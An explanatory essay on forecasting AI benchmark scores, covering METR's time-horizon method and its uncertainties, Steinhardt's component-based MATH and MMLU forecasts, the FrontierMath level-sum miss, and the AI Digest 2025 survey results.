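A forecaster who can read a benchmark's individual tasks can estimate how long each would take a skilled person, rather than comparing the benchmark as a whole with earlier ones. An estimate such as "this would take an expert a day" is still a judgement of difficulty, but the forecaster can use METR's time horizons to estimate when AI systems will manage tasks of that length.

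### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. A typical one-hour task is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

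Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then attempted most of the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model's results:

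success probability = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the S-shaped function from the capability scale. The slope, β, determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is much like the one for the capability scale, except that difficulty is now the logarithm of human working time, so a forecaster can estimate a task's difficulty before any model has tried it.

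The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### From a task's length to a date

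If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait until a model has a 50% chance at a task is

waiting time = log₂(task length / present horizon) × doubling time

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. If the present horizon is one hour, an eight-hour task is three doublings away, or one year at four months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so reaching an 80% chance of success would take another eight to ten months at that pace.

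A benchmark usually contains tasks of many lengths, so the forecaster calculates the chance of success on each and averages the results. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, which take people 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. If β is 1, the chance of success on each task simplifies to h/(h + t).

| Horizon | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
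| 1 hour | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 39% |
| 4 hours | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 61% |
| 16 hours | 98% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 81% |

The horizon has to double twice to go from one hour to four hours, and twice more to reach 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, the expected score is 61% after eight months and 81% after 16 months.

As on the capability scale, the score rises faster when the tasks are about equally hard. If all four tasks took four hours, the same three horizons would give 20%, 50% and 80%, so every two doublings of the horizon would add 30 points instead of about 20.

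Published doubling times differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. *BRIDGE* gives about six months, and Kwa and colleagues give 207 days, or nearly seven months.

| Doubling time | Wait for 61% | Wait for 81% | Score after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 71% |
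| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 61% |
| 207 days | 14 months | 27 months | 58% |

The choice moves the forecast for next year by 13 points and the date for 81% by 11 months.

Over one year, an error in the present horizon matters about as much as an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 30 minutes or two hours instead of one hour, the forecast after three doublings is 61% or 81% instead of 71%. Over longer periods, the doubling time matters far more. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At 218 days per doubling, it was 4.8 years away from tasks that take a month of work. Halving its horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, while making each doubling take twice as long would add 4.8 years.

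The slope matters most at high scores. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With this slope, the invented benchmark takes about 20 months instead of 16 to reach 81%. However, METR predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best when it gave every model the same slope, so a forecaster probably shouldn't rely heavily on one model's slope.

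### How well anyone knows the present horizon

In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on this version. The confidence interval for a recent model often extends from half the estimate to double it.

The March analysis shows how sensitive such estimates are. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's results. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the original fitted curve and pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The gap between that figure and the original equals about three months of progress if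 the horizon doubles every four months.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

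Each result depends on only a few tasks. *How to Game the METR Plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have raised its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error in a task's human time shifts the horizons of many models in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.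 If they had, the doubling time could change too.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the data contain almost no evidence of where such a model starts to fail.

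This limits the method for new benchmarks. A model with a 12-hour horizon would already score 77% on the invented benchmark, so a test that is hard for current models needs longer tasks. If a forecaster knows only that the horizon is at least 16 hours, the formula gives the maximum wait until it reaches a given length. Reaching 160 hours would take at most 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

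METR has since added more tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

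### Inferring human time from model scores

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and most benchmarks don't include human times. *BRIDGE* (February 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into hours. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the estimated human time by 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task is estimated to take people about five hours.

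With this conversion, *BRIDGE* estimates human times for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and two other benchmarks. It also estimates that horizons double about every six months, without needing human times for those benchmarks. This only partly supports METR's trend, because the conversion to hours still depends on METR's tasks.

The method is of limited use for forecasting a score. An estimate of five hours that comes entirely from models' results contains no new information about how hard the task is for models, and only puts those results into units that people understand. *BRIDGE* also leaves out Cybench tasks that no model solved, because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. For a benchmark on which every score is zero, the forecaster needs times from people.

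### Will the horizon keep doubling?

The waiting-time formula assumes exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues that an S-curve is at least as plausible. The paper's simplest S-curve, fitted to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025, grows fastest on 6 June 2025 and slows afterwards. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

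That comparison favours the S-curve, which has an extra parameter and was chosen to minimise this error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so a miss of an hour counts for much less on a long horizon than on a short one. METR also objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Newer results count against the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling when it is growing fastest. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off at about four and a half hours or less. Six months later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The task collection had changed by then, but even the harshest combination of corrections in METR's March analysis left the horizon above five hours.

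*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* also proposes a more complex model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model, which grows fastest on 21 November 2024, and one for reasoning training, which grows fastest on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough adds a third curve.

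METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours two months before the forecasts diverge. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the November update, which used longer tasks. That favours METR's curve, at least for tasks that a computer can check, but a gradual slowdown might not show up in a few months. The dispute matters a lot for forecasts beyond the next year. If horizons levelled off at eight hours, the score on the invented benchmark would never pass 71%.

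Growth could also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic from 5 November. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If horizon growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and the invented benchmark would reach 81% in about eight months instead of 16. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

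### Is time a good measure of difficulty?

Typing up a long interview and finding a subtle mistake in a proof might each take a person three hours, but they require different abilities, and there is no obvious reason they should be equally hard for a model. METR's rules address part of this problem by not counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could easily be divided among many people or models.

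*Tracking Difficulty with Feature Portfolios* (May 2026) states the objection more precisely. A good measure for forecasting should be measurable in advance, intuitive, and stable in its trend. It should also be sufficient, which means that a forecaster who knows a task's length would learn little more about its difficulty from other facts about the task. The post argues that working time probably fails this last condition, because a vaguely specified two-hour task may be harder for a model than a clearly specified one.

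Kwa and colleagues found that, across METR's full range of tasks, the logarithm of human working time accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. Job price, another plausible measure of difficulty, did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, as METR (2026) mentions in a January note on the limits of its method.

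Human working time is much less useful for distinguishing between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster can use time to estimate a model's average score on many two-hour tasks, but not to predict which ones it will solve.

Doubling the human time a task takes also adds more difficulty in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, and is close to the straight line elsewhere. The formula would predict that models manage 20-minute tasks two doublings, or eight months, after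 five-minute tasks, but they would probably manage both at about the same time.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether "messiness" makes tasks harder than their length suggests. They scored each of the longer tasks by counting how many of 16 features it had, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. Three extra points would lower a 50% chance of success to about 26%. With a slope of 1, that is equivalent to making the task nearly three times as long, or to about six months of progress at four months per doubling.

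So working time isn't enough to predict success on individual tasks, but the trend held up better. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. Models reached a given success rate later on the messier tasks, but their progress wasn't noticeably slower. The test didn't include very messy tasks, though. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

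Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that progress on real work is slower. It reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to forecast the automation of jobs. It matters less for forecasting most benchmarks, because their tasks, like METR's, are self-contained and automatically checked.

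A task's domain can matter more than its messiness. According to METR's January note, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who applied the software horizon to a visual computer use benchmark would be about two years too early.

A forecaster also has to know whose time she is estimating. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Models succeeded at the rates expected from the contractors' times. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and models failed it in all 30 attempts. Using maintainers' times instead of contractors' for a benchmark would make the forecast date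 9 to 17 months earlier.

*Tracking Difficulty with Feature Portfolios* suggests recording several properties of each task, not just time. Its preferred property is the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to finish the task. For long tasks, this is easier to measure than unaided human time, because few programmers now want to work for days without AI help. But AI labour gets cheaper, so the same task may cost less next year, and the post recommends keeping separate collections of tasks for different dates.

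If the benchmark already has some scores above zero, the forecaster can use a simpler remedy and choose the horizon that reproduces the current best score. On the invented benchmark, a score of 39% implies a horizon of one hour, whatever METR reports for the same model on its own tasks. Fitting the horizon this way corrects for the error if every task is five times as long as she thought, or if horizons for the skill are shorter than those for software by a constant factor. She still has to assume that the fitted horizon will grow at the rate METR reports. If the best score is 0%, she can't fit a horizon, and any error in her estimated task times will shift the forecast date.

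## Building a forecast from parts: MATH and FrontierMath

A forecaster can also split a benchmark into parts, forecast each part and add up the results. One way is to sort the tasks by kind and estimate what share of each kind models will solve. If 60% of the tasks are easy and models will solve 90% of those, while 40% are hard and models will solve 20% of those, the forecast is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Another way is to start from today's best score, list the improvements that could raise it, and add their likely gains. Both methods replace a single judgement that the benchmark is hard with several smaller ones that other people can check separately.

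The second way worked well for MATH in 2022, after forecasters had badly underestimated scores on it the year before. The first way would have missed the FrontierMath score by 34 points in 2025.

### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built the benchmark, expected it to stay hard for AI in the near future. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for the end of June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high.

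These forecasts rise by 0.5 to 0.9 in log-odds from each deadline to the next. The actual score rose by 2.6 before the first deadline, when Google's Minerva reached 50.3%.

Google published that result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the 2022 miss was therefore partly luck, but the forecast of 21% for 2023 would have been wrong anyway.

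Hypermind's forecasters also predicted scores on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than they expected, so raising all the forecasts would have made that one less accurate.

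The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind also limited how wide their distributions could be on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which could enter any distribution. Samotsvety still gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

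### Counting the points Minerva had left

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best MATH score for 30 June 2023. They listed considerations, looked up facts, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them. They had measurements from Minerva of how much each of several methods helped, which forecasters in 2021 lacked.

The group began with the problems that Minerva's majority vote got wrong. A smaller version of the model had solved at least 68% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and Steinhardt guessed that the full-sized model would have solved around 80%. If so, for up to 30 of the missing 50 percentage points, the model could already produce the right answer but did not pick it. The group also estimated that calculation errors accounted for about 15 of the missing points, which Steinhardt thought would probably be fairly easy to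 fix. He could not add the 15 to the 30 because they might overlap, since a model that makes calculation errors in most of its attempts at a problem may still get it right in one of them.

The group then listed possible improvements and used mostly Minerva's results to estimate how many points each would add. For example, taking the most common answer had added almost 17 points over a single attempt, so a better way of choosing among answers might plausibly add another 8, and at most 25.

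They estimated the gain from a better-trained model more indirectly. Google built Minerva from PaLM, a language model trained on too little data for its size. Training it on enough data would help about as much as making it four times bigger. Minerva's largest version was 8.7 times bigger than the next largest and scored 7 points higher. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is about two thirds of an 8.7-fold one, which gives a gain of between 4 and 5 points, and Steinhardt wrote down 4.

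Further training on mathematical text might add 5 points, better step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5, and a larger model about 2. The five gains add up to 23 points if we take the middle of each range. Steinhardt did not expect all of them to happen within a year, so his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to a score of 71%. He gave a 25% chance of gaining less than 14 points and a 20% chance of gaining more than 28. He assumed that Google or another large organisation would try to improve the score.

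### The trend, slowed down

Steinhardt made a second estimate by extrapolating the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would take it to 85.1%. An S-curve through the same two scores gives 88%.

Both calculations treat a single jump as a steady rate of progress. Steinhardt looked at other benchmarks and found that scores on many had risen very quickly at first and more slowly later. On one, scores rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. He guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which again gives 71%.

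The exact agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 60% pace was a guess, and a forecaster who already has one estimate can easily choose a slowdown that matches it. A pace of 40% would have given 64%, and a pace of 80% would have given 78%.

Steinhardt also allowed for a year in which nobody improved the score. By his count, researchers had published six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the rate of major papers on mathematics at 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither. But a year without one kind of paper is probably also a year without the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH or use all of Minerva's methods, so he raised his estimate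 to 12%.

Combining everything by intuition gave him a median of 71%. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, had a median of 74%, so he raised his own a little. His final forecast was:

| Chance that the score is lower | Best MATH score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 33% | 66% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% |

### The same method on MMLU

More companies had tested models on MMLU, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend there. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. He expected them to rise at 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points over the next year.

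He also noticed a gain that required no new ideas. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up 19 of the 57. It scored 75.0% on them, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla. A model as good as the better of the two on every subject would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that somebody would build one within the year.

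He treated 74.2% as the real starting point. Adding 10.8 points for the trend gave 85%, while adding 5 points for other likely improvements gave 79%. His final median was 82%, after allowing for a year without new models.

Adding the trend to 74.2% risks counting some progress twice, because combining existing methods is one way scores have risen in the past. Starting from 67.5%, the trend alone would have given 78%. Even the higher forecast, which started from 74.2%, was too low.

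### Right total, wrong parts

On 30 June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast.

He had published his reasoning a year earlier, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. He estimated how much each change had contributed, but these estimates are also guesses because nobody had tested the changes separately.

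| Improvement | Points forecast in 2022 | Points estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among several answers | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained language model | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The total was close to his median of 21, but only one of the five listed gains matched its forecast. He overestimated the gains in the first two rows and underestimated the others, and the errors largely cancelled out.

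The 8 points for reasoning came unexpectedly from training meant only to make the model write its steps in a tidy format. The researchers had GPT-4 write out solutions, kept the ones with correct answers, and trained the model on them. Steinhardt thinks this also improved the model's accuracy, because similar training had raised another model's score on a simpler mathematics benchmark from 74% to 82%.

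The −1 arises because that extra training included less than a tenth as much mathematical text as Minerva had received. He had assumed that each new model would keep all the advantages of the last one.

The first row has a zero mostly because of the question's rules. The same researchers had found a better way of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the question did not allow. With it, the score would have been about 80%, roughly his 68th percentile. GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code less than two months after the deadline. His distribution was wide enough to cover any of these results, so the forecast did not depend on the rules favouring him.

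On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the progress to come from larger and better language models. GPT-4 set the record without the special prompting or document search he had also considered.

### How other forecasters compared

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did overall. Its medians were close to his but a little higher, which helped on MMLU more than it hurt on MATH.

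Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Their distribution for MATH was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Around the time of Steinhardt's forecast, their median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% a company could reach by combining two existing models. If they had listed the likely gains, they would have seen that their median was too low.

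Forecasts for several years ahead were less accurate. In July 2022, the median forecast for June 2025 on Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) was 88%, and models passed that at least six months early. The median was 95% when the question closed in January 2025, and the answer was 94.8%, but users could change their forecasts until the deadline and could look up recent scores by then.

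Another comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, apparently because many had not taken Minerva's result into account. They raised their forecasts in the second round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

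| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score in 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best MMLU score in 2024 | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score in 2024 on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecast for MATH scores −1.54 under the logarithmic rule, and the superforecasters' scores −2.38. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts were less wrong on every question.

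This advantage did not extend beyond AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend, or even a forecast of no change. That is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result is weak evidence of how well people forecast benchmarks on which scores jump.

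Steinhardt was surprised that the experts did so well, because he had thought AI researchers were even more pessimistic than the 2021 forecasters. His impression came from informal conversations, whereas tournament participants had to give numbers and could earn small rewards for accuracy. He suspects that their extra effort explains part of the difference, although experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

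### Adding up FrontierMath's levels

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024, a month before OpenAI reported o3's score on it. In May 2025, the Epoch AI researcher who later reviewed the 2025 survey wrote that the best score should clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

In that review, the researcher argued that even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable at the time. About 25% of the problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level. If models could solve most of the graduate-level problems by December, the score might be close to 25% + 50% = 75%.

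The result was 40.7%, and the survey's median forecast had been 40%.

Even if the argument is right, the sum is too high. It counts every problem in the first two levels as solved, but the argument is only that models would solve most of the graduate-level ones. If they had solved 95% of the undergraduate problems, 80% of the graduate ones and 10% of the research ones, the score would have been 66%.

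The shares were also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, they described the benchmark as of November 2024. By the end of February 2025, only 20% of the problems were at undergraduate level and 40% were at graduate level, while the share at research level had grown to 40%. With these shares, the same reasoning gives 60% instead of 75%, which removes almost half of the error.

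### Why the levels misled

The rest of the error comes mainly from the assumption that models would master one level before moving on to the next. OpenAI's tests of o3-mini had already shown this was wrong. As *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out, the model solved 28% of the research-level problems, barely less than its average on the whole benchmark. Since that average was about 32%, it must have solved only about a third of the easier problems.

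One reason is that models can sometimes guess an answer. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring answers such as very large numbers, which anyone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. But a model can still use an informal argument to work out the probable answer without proving it. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) describes o3-mini as a "vibes-based" solver that knows a great deal but lacks precision and rigour. Such a model may correctly answer a research-level problem that is hard for people mainly because the proof is hard, yet fail a graduate-level problem that needs a long, exact calculation.

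Guessing raises scores, so it can't directly explain why the best score was lower than 75%. But it can mislead a forecaster about what a score means. If o3 was like o3-mini, its correct answers came from all three levels. But its score of about 25% matched the share of undergraduate problems, so a forecaster could easily have concluded that models had solved the first level and would solve the second one next.

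The Epoch AI researcher also admits overreacting to o3, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% so soon after the benchmark's release. The 25% was OpenAI's own figure, whereas the year-end result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%. A rise from 25% to 75% would have been an increase of 2.2 in log-odds. The actual rise, from 18.7% to 40.7%, was half as large in log-odds.

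Measuring how well a model does at each level doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and experts, and to OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved five. Most of the 23 were at research level, so Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the mix of levels in the full benchmark. This predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark.

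Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easier than others at the same level. There were also very few of them. Only three were at graduate level, which had a weight of 40%, so each one moved the estimate by 13 points.

### Faulty problems

Nobody, including the researcher, knew in 2025 how many of the problems were faulty. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that about one in 20 contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the three levels discussed here. About a third of the problems had fatal errors, so the highest achievable score was about 67%, and 75% was probably out of reach.

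If the fatal errors were spread evenly across the levels, a model that solved every sound undergraduate and graduate problem and no research problems would have scored two thirds of 60%, or 40%, almost exactly the actual result. This match is a coincidence, because models were still failing many of the easier problems and solving some of the research ones. A forecaster who checked only the total would wrongly conclude that the levels had predicted which problems models could solve.

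Models took much longer to approach 75% on the original problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the record in 2026 was 50%.

### Sorting problems by what models have done

A forecaster can also divide the problems by models' past results instead of by how hard they are for people. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) did this. The best score on a single run was 29%, but models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. That leaves 28% that models could solve only sometimes and 43% that they had never solved.

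Epoch AI checked whether more attempts would shrink the last group. It ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, and each later doubling added less, down to 1.5 points for going from 16 to 32. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each of them 100 more times, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited attempts by all the models would solve less than 70% of the benchmark.

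That limit is close to the 67% ceiling implied by the fatal errors, so many of the problems that models never solved may have been faulty rather than hard. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered cautious.

These groups give a useful range for a forecast. If models only became more reliable on the problems they could sometimes solve, the score would end up between 29% and 57%. Two and a half months later the score was 40.7%, about 40% of the way from the bottom of that range to the top. MATH can be divided the same way. Minerva scored 50% and, by Steinhardt's estimate, could sometimes solve about 80% of the problems. A year later the best score was 69.6%, almost two thirds of the way from 50% to 80%. In both cases, some of the gain may have come from problems that no model had solved before.

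### Why one sum worked and the other did not

Steinhardt based his estimates on how models performed. He knew how many points Minerva had gained from voting and from its size, and he added further gains to its existing score. The FrontierMath calculation used the problems' difficulty for people, and nobody had checked whether it would reproduce a current model's score. Assuming that a model solved every undergraduate problem and no others would have given a plausible total of 20% to 25%, but o3-mini's results at each level would have shown that the assumption was wrong.

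The sum also left out time. It gives 75% for whenever models can do the graduate-level problems, but no reason to expect that in December 2025 rather than a year later. Steinhardt asked what companies were likely to do within twelve months and estimated the probability that they would do nothing.

Steinhardt's method also allowed errors to cancel. If a forecaster adds five gains, each with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total has a standard deviation of 4 × √5, or about 9 points, when the errors are independent, and 20 points when they are perfectly correlated. The FrontierMath sum, however, depended mostly on one assumption about graduate-level problems, which contributed 50 of the 75 points. If models solved only half of those problems, the forecast would be 25 points too high, and no other part of the sum could offset the error.

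These explanations fit the cases, but there are only three cases, and they are not independent. The 2023 records on MATH and MMLU both used GPT-4, so one unusually strong model affected how both of Steinhardt's forecasts turned out. The 75% figure for FrontierMath was less carefully worked out than Steinhardt's forecasts, and its author defended it afterwards. Steinhardt's median for MATH would also have been further off if he had assumed a different slowdown or if the researchers had used permitted data.

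His method would have been much harder to use in August 2021. The only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nobody had measured what voting or extra mathematical training would add, so a forecaster could have listed very few gains with any confidence. She could still have widened her distribution, because researchers had tried so few methods and because there was a precedent for a large jump. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

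## The 2025 survey and the Cybench miss

The forecasts for MATH and FrontierMath came mostly from individuals and small groups. The AI Digest survey is a broader test, because hundreds of people forecast five benchmarks for the same date and some explained their reasoning. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, where some respondents had argued that the tasks were hard.

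### How the respondents did

AI Digest found most of the 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Every question was optional. Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question, and a little over a third of them added a valid 80% credible interval.

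| Benchmark | Best score given at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. Even on Cybench, seven in ten intervals did, so most of the respondents who gave one had allowed for a score as high as 82%. For AI companies' revenues, only 58% of the intervals contained the answer. But five benchmarks in a single year are weak evidence of calibration, because an unusually good or bad year for AI would affect all five. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI revised that result after writing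 its analysis.

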